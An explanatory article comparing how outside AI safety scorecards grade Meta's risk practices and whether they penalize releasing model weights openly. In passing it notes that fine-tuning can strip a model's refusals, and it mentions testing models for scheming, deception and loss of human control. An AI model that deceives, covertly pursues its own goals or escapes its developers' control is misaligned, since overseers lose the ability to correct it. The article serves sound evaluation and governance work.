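# How external AI safety scorecards grade Meta, and whether they penalize open release

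## The scorecards, their methods and what open weights are

In AI safety scorecards, outside organizations publish comparable grades for how AI companies manage the risks of their systems. Meta has done badly on most of them. The best-known, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, gave it F, D and D in the first three editions and D+ in the fourth (2026). For most of that time Meta also let anyone download its best models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept theirs on their own servers. Critics of Meta take the grades as a fair record of its conduct. Defenders of open release suspect that the graders wrote the criteria with closed companies in mind, and so mark Meta down for publishing its models at all. Others agree that publishing models lowers a company's grade and think it should. Mistral, a French company that also offers its models for download, came last in the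 Index in July 2026 and told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

### Weights, fine-tuning and Meta's releases

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, many billions of them in a large model. Training adjusts these weights little by little until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them and offers access only through its own products or a paid interface.

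The developer of a closed model can see and filter incoming requests, ban accounts, fix a flaw for every user at once, or withdraw the model. After an open release, copies run on machines the developer does not control. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to keep any filters around it, and the developer cannot recall it. Open weights also let outside researchers examine the model directly, and a hospital or bank can run it without sending data to anyone.

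Much of the argument over safety concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Developers fine-tune their own models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can use the same technique to remove the refusals. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but the customer's examples pass through the developer's systems, where staff or software can screen them.

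Publishing a model's weights also involves less openness than "open source" suggests, because a company can release them while saying little about the training data or the tests run before release. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), reporting on a Stanford-led index of disclosure, names Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as developers that release open models but disclose little.

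Meta's open releases were named Llama. The first Llama went to approved researchers in early 2023. Starting with Llama 2 in July of that year, Meta let the public download the weights under its own licence, and it did the same with Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. On 8 April 2026 it switched to a closed model, Muse Spark, which runs the Meta AI assistant in its apps. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the same day, announced revised safety rules for the company's most advanced deployments, "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed models". (An API is the paid interface through which other companies' software uses a model.) Meta returned to open release in August 2026 with another model, Muse Glimmer, the Hindustan Times reported that month.

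The first three editions of the AI Safety Index all date from Meta's Llama years. The Institute stopped collecting evidence for the fourth on 3 June 2026, eight weeks after Muse Spark was released and about two months before Muse Glimmer.

### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute is a US-based nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The Index reflects some of the Institute's own policy positions. For example, one item records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The Institute's staff choose the companies and assemble the evidence, but they do not give the grades.

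For the 2026 edition the staff picked nine companies, mainly by their rank on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and by their continued investment in frontier systems, with at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. They then gathered evidence on 37 indicators, an indicator being a single item such as "bug bounties" or "watermarking". The indicators fall into six domains, and each domain receives one grade:

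- Risk assessment, with six indicators, concerns the testing of a company's current flagship models: whether it looks for dangerous capabilities, runs trials of how much a model helps people to do harm, and lets outsiders test before release.
- Current harms has nine. Four are results on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The others include user privacy, military use, the record of incidents, and protection of a model's safeguards against fine-tuning.
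- Safety frameworks has four, all about a company's published rules for severe risks.
- Existential safety, also with four, covers plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, controls on models in internal use, and safety research.
- Governance and accountability has one indicator on the company's legal structure and three on whistleblowing.
- Information sharing is the largest, with ten, ranging from the publication of a model's standing instructions to lobbying on safety laws.

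Most of the evidence is public: technical reports on models, research papers, policies, interviews with executives, benchmark results and press investigations. To fill gaps, the Institute e-mailed the companies a survey of 35 questions on 20 April 2026, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Z.ai answered, but the other four companies did not.

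The staff arranged all this in grading sheets, by company and indicator, and passed them to seven outside reviewers. The panel includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in the domains that match the reviewer's expertise. The sheets describe absolute standards, so all nine companies could in principle earn an A. No formula converts the indicators into a grade, so a reviewer who thinks outside testing matters far more than bug bounties may give it more weight.

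The Institute converts the reviewers' letter grades into points on the US school scale (A is 4.0, B 3.0, C 2.0, D 1.0 and F 0, with pluses and minuses in between and 4.3 for an A+). It averages these points to get a company's score in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each domain therefore counts for one sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten, and raising one domain by a full letter lifts the overall score by about 0.17.

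The published letters are less precise than the scores behind them. Anthropic's six domain letters in July 2026 were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which average 2.55 when converted back into points, but its overall score was 2.66. Rounding probably explains the gap. Each letter seems to stand for the lowest score in its band, so a 2.66 is still a C+ when B- starts at 2.7. A company's grade recalculated from the letters alone will therefore probably be somewhat low.

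The reviewers' freedom to weigh indicators as they like is the part of the design that matters most to the dispute over open release. The Institute publishes averages and some of the reviewers' comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can calculate how many points Meta lost on a given indicator, or tell whether one reviewer marked Meta down for open release while another ignored it. The domain scores do limit how large such an effect could be.

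The Index has also changed over time. The Future of Life Institute dates its editions to November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* put the number of indicators in the first edition at 42. The panel graded six companies in that edition, seven in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and eight in the winter edition, published that December. The two most recent editions are the safest to compare, since 35 of the 37 indicators in the 2026 edition come from the winter edition and the panel is nearly the same.

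### SaferAI and the written rules

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Its central promise is usually that the company will apply stated safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that the model has reached a dangerous level of ability, called a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found such thresholds in nine companies' policies, including Meta's. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it.

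SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores these documents. When its first ratings came out in October 2024, its founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that they were meant to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk (Chow, 2024). SaferAI graded companies out of 5 at the time, and in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* it reserved the label "strong" for grades above 4, which no company reached.

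The current method is different, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. It assesses safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, such as an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for biological weapons.

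Each criterion receives a score from 0 to 100%. Zero means that the framework does not mention the criterion, 50% that it covers it in moderate detail with important gaps, and 100% that it could hardly do better. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than loose ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring, two more checked it for consistency, and SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind every score. Readers can therefore contest individual judgments about Meta, which they cannot do with the Index's confidential grades. SaferAI also discloses a possible conflict of interest, since it helped write G42's framework, which it then placed third of twelve.

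The study grades companies against the practices of mature high-risk industries, so a low percentage needs careful interpretation. The twelve companies scored between 8% and 34%. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score only 51%.

Scores from the first round cannot be compared with later ones. Semafor described the 2025 round as the same analysis SaferAI ran in October 2024. But according to Stelling and colleagues, the first round drew on all public documents, including research papers and technical reports on models, while the new method counts only the framework. They made the change partly because large companies publish more and would gain from the volume alone. Meta's score therefore depends only on what it writes in its framework, including anything about release, and the act of releasing weights cannot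 change it.

### Two other scorecards

AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who launched it in April 2024 and described himself in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) as unfunded and unaffiliated. He listed actions that companies should take for safety and scored the companies on them. The rebuilt version (AI Lab Watch, 2025) has seven weighted categories. The heaviest are risk assessment, at 27%, and the prevention of scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own goals), at 21%. He puts limited trust in the totals, and wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he mostly sees the site as a collection of information.

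The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, awards up to 100 points for what a developer discloses about its flagship model, not for how safe the model is. One item in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, for instance, covers which of seven methods the company used to acquire its training data. Fortune (2023) reported that the first edition assessed Meta on Llama 2; the 2025 report draws on Llama 4's documentation.

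| Scorecard | Who grades | What they grade | On what evidence | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Seven outside reviewers, whom the Future of Life Institute selects | Companies' safety practices in six domains | Public documents, benchmark results, press reports and a company survey | About twice a year; four editions from November 2024 to July 2026 |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI's own researchers | The text of safety frameworks, on 65 criteria | The frameworks alone (all public documents in the first round) | Irregularly; first in October 2024, latest update July 2026 |
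| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Companies' actions against catastrophic risks, in seven categories | Mainly public information | Irregularly; from April 2024, latest update September 2025 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | University researchers led from Stanford | Disclosure about a flagship model, out of 100 points | What the developer discloses | Nominally every year; October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025 |

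The four scorecards are not independent, because the AI Safety Index draws on two of the others. Its safety-frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, and its existential-safety domain draws on AI Lab Watch's record of published research. The Index's reviewers still give their own grades, but if SaferAI overlooked a passage in Meta's framework, or AI Lab Watch missed a paper, the same gap could affect two scorecards.

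A newer kind of assessment grades how models behave rather than a company's testing, governance and treatment of employees. In December, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, on which open-weight models did worst.

### What the graders cannot see

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it depends on what companies choose to disclose. Its staff say that they often cannot distinguish a company with poor practices from one that merely reports poorly. They cannot verify individual claims and have to assume that official reports are true. Some practices are left out of the grading because companies rarely discuss them, such as spending on protecting model weights from theft, an example the Institute gives. It also concedes that a focus on documents may undervalue safety culture.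 One reviewer called the current-harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", since benchmarks miss damage such as self-harm linked to chatbots. Reviewers may also weigh evidence as they see fit, so their weightings will differ.

SaferAI's method has a more serious version of the same problem, because it gives companies points for promises whether or not they keep them. Elon Musk's company xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without the customary report. A company can also get credit for having a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that no model would ever reach it.

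Open release only partly eases this difficulty. Researchers can download an open-weight model and test its refusals, its knowledge of pathogens or its skill at hacking without the developer's permission. But they can't learn from the model what the company tested before release, who had the authority to stop the release, or what happens to an employee who objects. Most of the Index's 37 indicators concern this kind of conduct. For these, graders rely on documents, survey answers and the press to assess Meta, as they do for every other company.

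## The view that Meta's grades reflect its conduct

A company that publishes a model's weights can still test the model for dangerous abilities first, let outsiders check the tests, protect employees who raise concerns and answer its graders' questions. People who think the grades reflect Meta's conduct argue that it lost marks mostly on matters like these, and that a closed company with the same record would have done about as badly. The reasons given by the AI Safety Index's reviewers mostly support this view. But a few of those reasons concern weights, and in one domain Meta's grade looks lower than the evidence suggests it should be.

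### Four editions of low grades

The first edition used a different set of indicators, so only its overall result appears here.

| Edition | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | F (0.65) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | D (1.06) | D | D+ | D+ | F | D- | D |
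| Winter 2025 | D (1.10) | D | D+ | D+ | F | D | D- |
| Summer 2026 | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |

Meta's score has risen with each edition but has not reached the C range. More than half of the total rise came between the first and second editions, when the Institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, so it is hard to tell how much of that early gain reflects a change at Meta.

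In 2026 Meta moved from sixth of eight companies to fourth of nine, which the Future of Life Institute put near the top of its two-page summary. Meta rose mainly because two rivals' scores fell between the two editions, xAI's from 1.17 to 0.65 and Z.ai's from 1.12 to 0.88. Meta would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10. It is now alone in the middle of the field, well behind Google DeepMind at 2.01.

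The agreement between editions is weaker evidence than it looks because the panels overlap. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur graded in each of the three most recent editions. If these four judge Meta too harshly, the error would recur each time. Their stated reasons are therefore more informative than the repeated low grades.

### Testing before release

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantial tests for abilities linked to large-scale attacks, such as bioterrorism. The Institute advised Meta to test more and to publish the results with its next models. That December it asked Meta to explain its methods and share more about its internal and external testing. Meta got a D for risk assessment both times.

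Meta had far more to show by the summer of 2026. According to the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers, Meta assessed Muse Spark for three kinds of severe risk:

- On chemical and biological weapons, Meta concluded that the model without safeguards reached its "high risk" threshold, since it could not rule out that the model would substantially help an attacker. It judged that its safeguards brought the remaining risk down to moderate or lower, and released the model on that basis.
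- On hacking and online fraud, it rated the risk as moderate.
- On loss of human control over the model, it rated the risk as moderate or lower.

Testers can underestimate a model because it refuses a task or fails by chance. Meta's testers therefore used a version of Muse Spark without refusals in their biological tests, and allowed up to 30 attempts at some hacking challenges.

Eight outside firms also took part. Apollo Research looked for deception and loss of control, Irregular tested hacking, Scale AI and HandshakeAI tested the model's resistance to harmful requests, and four firms, including SecureBio, worked on biological risk. They finished before Meta began using Muse Spark broadly inside the company. OpenAI told the Institute that outside tests of its model ended after broad internal use had begun.

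Yet Meta's grade rose only to D+, a full letter below the C+ that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received. In its account of the grades, the Institute singles out Meta for only one omission, the lack of tests for manipulation (a model's ability to change people's beliefs by illegitimate means). But its staff found no such tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 either.

Two larger gaps are industry-wide. No company ran a human uplift trial on the model under review. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The staff also found no company that had commissioned an independent review of its safety tests. An independent reviewer checks whether the company designed its own experiments well and reported them honestly, whereas an outside tester runs new experiments on the model. The lack of an independent review is a fair criticism of Meta, but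 it can't explain why Meta trails Anthropic, which hasn't had one either. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of whether large developers have followed their own safety frameworks.

Doubts about the outside testers' independence may explain some of the difference. Meta did not say whether its testers had financial or commercial ties to it, or whether they could publish their findings freely. Meta backs one of them, Scale AI. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their testers too, and Anthropic's entry lists only one outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute.

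The D+ is harder to explain given the grading instructions, which describe a D as fragmented testing with no external review and a C as partial testing with little outside input. Meta's work on Muse Spark seems closer to a C. Perhaps the reviewers thought the tests were poor, or gave limited credit for one much fuller report from a company with a weak record. Meta's grade in this domain moved in the direction its conduct would predict, but its level is hard to derive from the evidence.

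None of these criticisms depends on Meta releasing its weights. A company runs dangerous-capability tests before release whether it plans to publish the weights or keep them private. The tests arguably matter more before an open release, because the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards if it missed something.

The Future of Life Institute also credits Meta with bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who find flaws, that cover catastrophic risks. But according to the evidence the institute's staff prepared for reviewers, Meta's bounty programme for its AI dates from 2023 and covers only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data from a model. It pays between $500 and $30,000, and Meta had not updated it since releasing Muse Spark. Anthropic, by contrast, pays up to $35,000 for a new method that reliably defeats its safeguards against harmful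 biological questions. Because the two descriptions of Meta's programme conflict, this is the least certain of its reported improvements.

### Children, chatbots and the New Mexico verdict

Meta's grade fell in only one domain in 2026, current harms, where it went from D+ to D-. The Institute had added two indicators to that domain, one on military use and one on serious incidents involving a company's AI products and how the company responded. Meta did badly on the second. One reviewer called the company "notorious for kids' safety issues", citing a $375 million jury finding, and reviewers also criticized its sexual-companion chatbots.

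Both complaints arise from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. Filings that became public in January 2026 alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had personally approved letting minors use chatbot companions for romantic and sexual purposes. They also alleged that Meta staff had repeatedly warned against this. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the state's account inaccurate and accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents. The jury later found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and for endangering children. It ordered the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, and the total implies 75,000 violations.

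The verdict is strong evidence about how Meta treats a known danger to its users. It is weaker evidence about AI, because it concerns Meta's platforms under a consumer-protection law and because Meta had asked the court before the trial to bar any mention of AI chatbots. The chatbot allegations fit the indicator better, but Meta disputes them. A reader who wants the Index to measure only how companies manage AI models could reasonably discount the verdict, though it would still matter to someone asking whether Meta acts on internal warnings.

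Neither complaint is about open weights. Meta runs the platforms and the companion chatbots itself, so it had as much control over them as the developer of a closed model has. It could set age limits, filter conversations or switch a feature off.

The Future of Life Institute lists Muse Spark's results on all four of the domain's safety benchmarks as "not available", while every other company has scores. The incident record may therefore have counted for more in Meta's grade than in its rivals' grades. The institute's staff recorded that Meta, like the other eight companies, trains on at least some users' data by default. Meta labels and watermarks realistic images made with its assistant, but the staff found no watermark for the assistant's text.

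Two indicators in the domain do involve weights. One assesses whether a company protects its safeguards against fine-tuning, which is difficult for a developer that has released its weights. The other, on privacy, favours open release because it credits companies whose models customers can run on their own machines. Meta's military work also has some connection with open release. In November 2024 Meta began to allow US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, and argued that downloadable models suit such work because users can adapt them to classified data without sending the data to anyone. But the reviewers explicitly criticized only Anthropic for military work.

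### Plans for severe risks

Meta's C- for safety frameworks was its best grade in any domain since the first edition. Reviewers praised its "strong threat modeling", which means identifying who might use a model to cause harm, which harms they might cause, and by what steps. But they found the framework's coverage of chemical and biological risks inadequate and complained that it does not disclose thresholds or give the board power over releases. A company could correct all of these faults by rewriting its framework, whether or not it releases its model weights openly.

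Meta's F for existential safety has not changed since July 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that its staff found no strategy at Meta for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, only signs that the company had begun to engage with the question. In April 2026 Meta added loss of control to the risks its framework covers. In the same revision, it removed a promise to stop development if a model reached the most dangerous level, and instead allowed development to continue with safeguards. The reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind of similar retreats.

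This F is weaker evidence about Meta than it seems, because five other companies also got one in 2026 and the best grade in the domain was a D+. Raising Meta's domain score from zero to a D+ would add only about 0.2 to its overall score. Meta probably scored above zero in the domain, since an F covers everything below 0.7. Its six letter grades convert to an average of 1.05, well below its actual overall score of 1.32, and part of the difference may come from this domain.

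Openness has some bearing here. In a 2024 post, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that open models are safer than closed ones because many people can examine them and no single company holds all the power. The Institute's staff included the post in their evidence but noted that it was not specifically about catastrophic risks. The domain covers how a company would detect and contain an AI system that works against its developers' intentions, which wide access to the weights does not address. A supporter of open release might object that the graders saw Meta's safety strategy and didn't recognize it as one. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly.

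### Whistleblowing rules and their enforcement

Whistleblowing dominates the governance domain, and the Future of Life Institute has given Meta similar advice on it three times. In July 2025 the Institute urged Meta to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. In December it asked for transparent protections and oversight bodies with real authority. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies, but Meta had not published its own, although it had given the Institute details through the survey.

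Meta says in its framework that employees can report breaches confidentially or anonymously, that the reports go to senior staff including the chief AI officer, and that people who report in good faith are safe from retaliation. Those details earned Meta some credit from the Future of Life Institute, which describes the quality of its policy as reasonable.

The reviewers then marked Meta down for its conduct, saying its grade was "brought down by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement" and by other cases of suppressing dissent. Current or former employees who sign such an agreement promise not to criticize the company in public. Enforcing one gives staff a reason to doubt any promise of protection, even if the agreement and the promise do not formally conflict. The reviewers also saw a gap between policy and conduct at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, but considered Meta's the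 sharpest.

The best evidence for the view that the grades reflect conduct comes from whistleblowing, where the reviewers could compare a written policy with reported behaviour and lower the grade based on that behaviour. None of this involves the release of weights.

### Information sharing and the survey

Meta's D- for information sharing in December 2025 was the lowest grade in that domain among the eight companies. The Future of Life Institute told Meta to complete the survey, take part in voluntary international standards, sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and say more in the documents that accompany its models. An open-weight developer can do all four. DeepSeek, which also publishes its weights, got a C-, though Chinese rules on labelling and incident reporting give companies there an advantage on some indicators.

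In 2026 the grade rose to D+. Reviewers still described a "weak disclosure record" and an adversarial attitude to safety regulation, but they noticed that Meta had begun to speak differently about the risks of advanced AI after its leadership changed. Meta does not publish the standing instructions it gives its assistant, or a full description of how its models should behave. Five other companies publish neither, including Google DeepMind, which got a B-. In its new framework, Meta promises to describe the intended behaviour of each of its most advanced models.

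Meta did not answer the survey for the December 2025 edition but did for the July 2026 edition. Not answering counted directly against it, because answering the survey is itself one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, going from an F to an A on that indicator would raise the domain score by 0.4 points and the overall score by less than 0.07.

Other companies' results suggest that skipping the survey did little direct harm to grades. Anthropic apparently skipped it for the July edition, since the Institute counted its completion of the December survey as an increase in transparency, but its information-sharing grade was A- both times. Google DeepMind was also praised for completing the December survey, yet its information-sharing grade fell from B to C. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer and still finished above Meta. A company that publishes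 a good deal can evidently skip the survey with little effect on its grade.

Meta published little, so the greater harm to its grade probably came from missing evidence. Nearly half of the survey concerns whistleblowing, and Meta had no public whistleblowing policy, so reviewers had few other ways to learn how it handles complaints. Its governance grade rose from D to D+ in the edition for which it answered the survey. The reviewers' criticism of Meta's enforcement record probably kept the gain small.

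The survey is also Meta's fullest known response to its graders. Meta gave TIME no comment on the Index's first edition in December 2024. Stone's statement about the New Mexico filings was a response to the attorney general, not to the Index.

### What made up the gain in 2026

Between the last two editions, Meta's letter grades, converted into points, rose by 0.6 in information sharing, 0.4 in safety frameworks, and 0.3 each in risk assessment and governance. They fell by 0.6 in current harms. Averaged across the six domains, the net gain was about 0.17, or 0.22 based on the unrounded scores. Without the fall in current harms, the overall gain would have been about 0.3.

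Meta produced a fuller framework, did more testing and completed a survey, and each of these has a plausible link to a domain that improved, as one would expect if the grades reflect conduct. But Meta also switched from an open-weight flagship to a closed one between the two editions, which could also explain the improvements.

The Future of Life Institute's advice to Meta changed at the same time. In July 2025 it asked for more investment in technical safety research, "especially tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models", meaning protections that survive when someone retrains the model. In December it asked for a culture that takes severe risks more seriously, including more caution about releasing weights. In 2026 it asked Meta to protect whistleblowers, make its danger thresholds measurable and set up audits of its framework, but did not mention weights.

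So the reviewers' complaints in 2025 were partly connected to open release. Most of what the Institute asked of Meta in both editions would have applied equally to a closed company. Although advice is not the same as a deduction, it is reasonable to suppose that panels behind such advice took some marks off for release, in current harms or elsewhere. The view that Meta's grades reflect its conduct can still hold if that deduction was small compared with the others.

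### Disclosure or conduct

Even if openness explains little of Meta's grades, one could also object that the Index mainly measures how much a company publishes. If so, Meta may have tested its models carefully for years without reporting it. This objection has some force because the Institute admits that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor reporting, and because Meta's grades improved in the edition for which it disclosed more.

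The objection does not fit the most damaging evidence against Meta. The internal warnings about chatbots and minors became public through a lawsuit, and the criticism of Meta's non-disparagement agreement is about the company's actions, not missing paperwork. In both cases, more information about Meta made its grades worse. If the Index rewarded only disclosure, Meta's current-harms grade would probably not have fallen in the year it became more forthcoming.

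The objection is much stronger for risk assessment, because reviewers know about Meta's tests largely from Meta's own report and survey answers. The grade could be too low if Meta leaves out good work, or too high if its report makes mediocre work look better than it is. Publication is also becoming part of a developer's legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to state how much outsiders were involved.

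By a rough calculation, Meta could have lost about 0.2 points in December 2025 by not disclosing its practices. This assumes that it was already doing everything that earned it a D+ in risk assessment, governance and information sharing the following July, and that it lost marks only because it had not told anyone. Raising those three grades to D+ would have increased its score from 1.10 to about 1.3, at the bottom of the D+ range.

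## SaferAI's ratings of Meta's written safety rules

SaferAI rates companies on what they promise in their safety frameworks, so its ratings leave out most of what Meta's critics complain about, including the New Mexico verdict and the non-disparagement agreement. Meta's ratings are low, but they are about level with those of Google DeepMind, which scores well ahead of Meta on the AI Safety Index.

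### Meta's scores since 2024

When SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, Meta had no safety framework, though it had promised one that May at an AI summit in Seoul. SaferAI rated Meta on its other public documents and judged its risk management "very weak", as Chow reported. Mistral got the same label, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak", and Anthropic led with a "moderate" 2.2 out of 5. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gives Meta's score for that year as 14%, or about 0.7 out of 5.

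By July 2025 Meta had a framework, and SaferAI gave it 22%. Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Meta's earlier score was 14%, but SaferAI had changed its method in the meantime, so the rise doesn't measure how much Meta improved.

SaferAI released its study of twelve frameworks that December and revised it in March 2026. In the study, Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21%, the fourth-highest score after Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and G42 (24%). The median was 18%. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, after Meta had replaced its framework, but the study's detailed scores all apply to the older one.

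### The first framework

Meta published the older document, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. It covered two kinds of risk, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. For each, Meta listed catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent and scenarios that could lead to them. The outcomes included a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network and widespread economic damage from very large-scale fraud and scams.

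Meta then set three risk levels. It would stop developing a model at the critical level, withhold one at the high level, and release one at the moderate level or below. Its main test for the upper levels was whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios, meaning roughly that an attacker could not succeed without it. The rules applied only to models more capable than the most advanced ones already in existence, so they would not have covered a new Llama that only matched its rivals.

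The second response mattered most because Meta had campaigned for open release. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) called Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession", but criticized omissions and ambiguities elsewhere in Meta's document.

### Where Meta gained and lost points

| Part | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of twelve |
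|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 49% | 35% | 11% | 20% |
| Overall | 21% | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% |

Meta was above the median in the first two parts and below it in the last two. It described the dangers fairly well for a company in this group, but wrote much less about its safeguards and who would check its decisions.

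In risk identification, Meta's best result was 41% for risk modelling, working out step by step how a model could lead to a disaster. This was higher than any other company's score. Stelling and colleagues credited Meta with publishing concrete scenarios and promising to map the causal pathways behind each outcome. Meta lost points because, like the other eleven companies, it had no process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet. It also set out general tests for including a risk, but didn't explain why the risks it left out failed them.

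Meta scored highest on risk analysis and evaluation. One criterion is whether "risk tolerance is at least qualitatively defined for all risks", meaning whether a company describes, at least in words, the most harm it would accept. Meta's list of outcomes to prevent earned 75%, the top score. Another criterion is whether a company has a policy to pause development if safeguards fall short. Meta got 50%, level with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its promise to stop was clear, but Stelling and colleagues objected that the "uniquely enable" test measured danger relative to what was already possible, rather than by the absolute harm a model could do.

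In risk treatment, Meta did better than any other company at planning for new risks that appear after release. It scored 50% for its process for finding these risks and 75% for including them in its assessments, but only 10% for its security measures.

Governance was the weakest part. Meta got 75% for explaining how it decides whether to go ahead with a model, but 10% for outside audit and 0% for both internal audit and having an executive in charge of risk. With each of the four parts counting for a quarter of the total, governance accounts for about 8.5 of the 13 points between Meta and Anthropic and treatment for about 5, while the other two parts nearly cancel out. An open-weight developer can appoint an auditor or a risk officer as easily as a closed one can, so most of the gap has no obvious connection with open release.

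### The same criteria in the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index takes individual criteria from SaferAI for its safety-frameworks domain. Two of the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets for the summer 2025 edition, *Risk Identification* (2025) and *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), list SaferAI's criteria under the same numbering, along with a weight for each criterion and a percentage for each company.

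On those sheets, Meta scores 33% for identifying risks and 36% for analysing them, the highest of five companies in both. Stelling and colleagues later gave it 23% and 27%. Meta's change log lists no revision of the framework between those dates, so the difference must come from the scoring. For example, Meta's score on the criterion for describing risk tolerance in words fell from 90% to 75%. Because two scorings of the same text can differ by ten points, Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is too small to be meaningful.

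Because the two scorecards share criteria, low marks on both are weaker evidence than low marks from two independent assessments would be. But the Index's reviewers also depart from SaferAI's ratings. In December 2025 they gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its safety framework and Meta a D+, a full letter lower, although Stelling and colleagues had scored the two companies almost equally. The reviewers may have thought DeepMind's framework was better in ways that the 65 criteria miss, or they may have trusted Meta less to follow its own rules.

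### Whether the criteria assume a closed model

Two groups of criteria in SaferAI's method look awkward for a company that publishes its weights. The containment criteria cover securing the weights against theft or against the model copying itself elsewhere. The deployment criteria cover safeguards against misuse once people have access to the model.

Even a developer that plans to release a model's weights has to protect the model during testing and for as long as it holds the model back. Meta accepted this in its first framework, where it promised that access to a critical model would be "strictly limited to a small number of experts". SaferAI gave Meta 75% for statements like this about how tightly it would contain a model at each risk level.

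SaferAI gave Meta 10% for its security measures, which Meta barely described. Amazon, which got 74%, gave nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. Meta could have described the security of its unreleased models in similar detail without giving up open release, so its low score is hard to blame on openness.

The deployment criteria are a better example of assuming that the model is closed. Stelling and colleagues list fine-tuning, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring of its use as examples of deployment measures. A developer can fine-tune a model before publishing the weights, but it loses control of filters and monitoring afterwards.

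OpenAI received the top score for deployment thresholds, 75%. It set targets for its safeguards to resist attempts to bypass them, detect harmful use, and restrict some access to vetted users. An open-weight developer could try to meet the first target by testing whether refusals survive retraining, but it has no practical way to meet the other two after release. No criterion mentions open release, but the rating indirectly penalizes it because open-weight developers can't practically provide part of a good answer.

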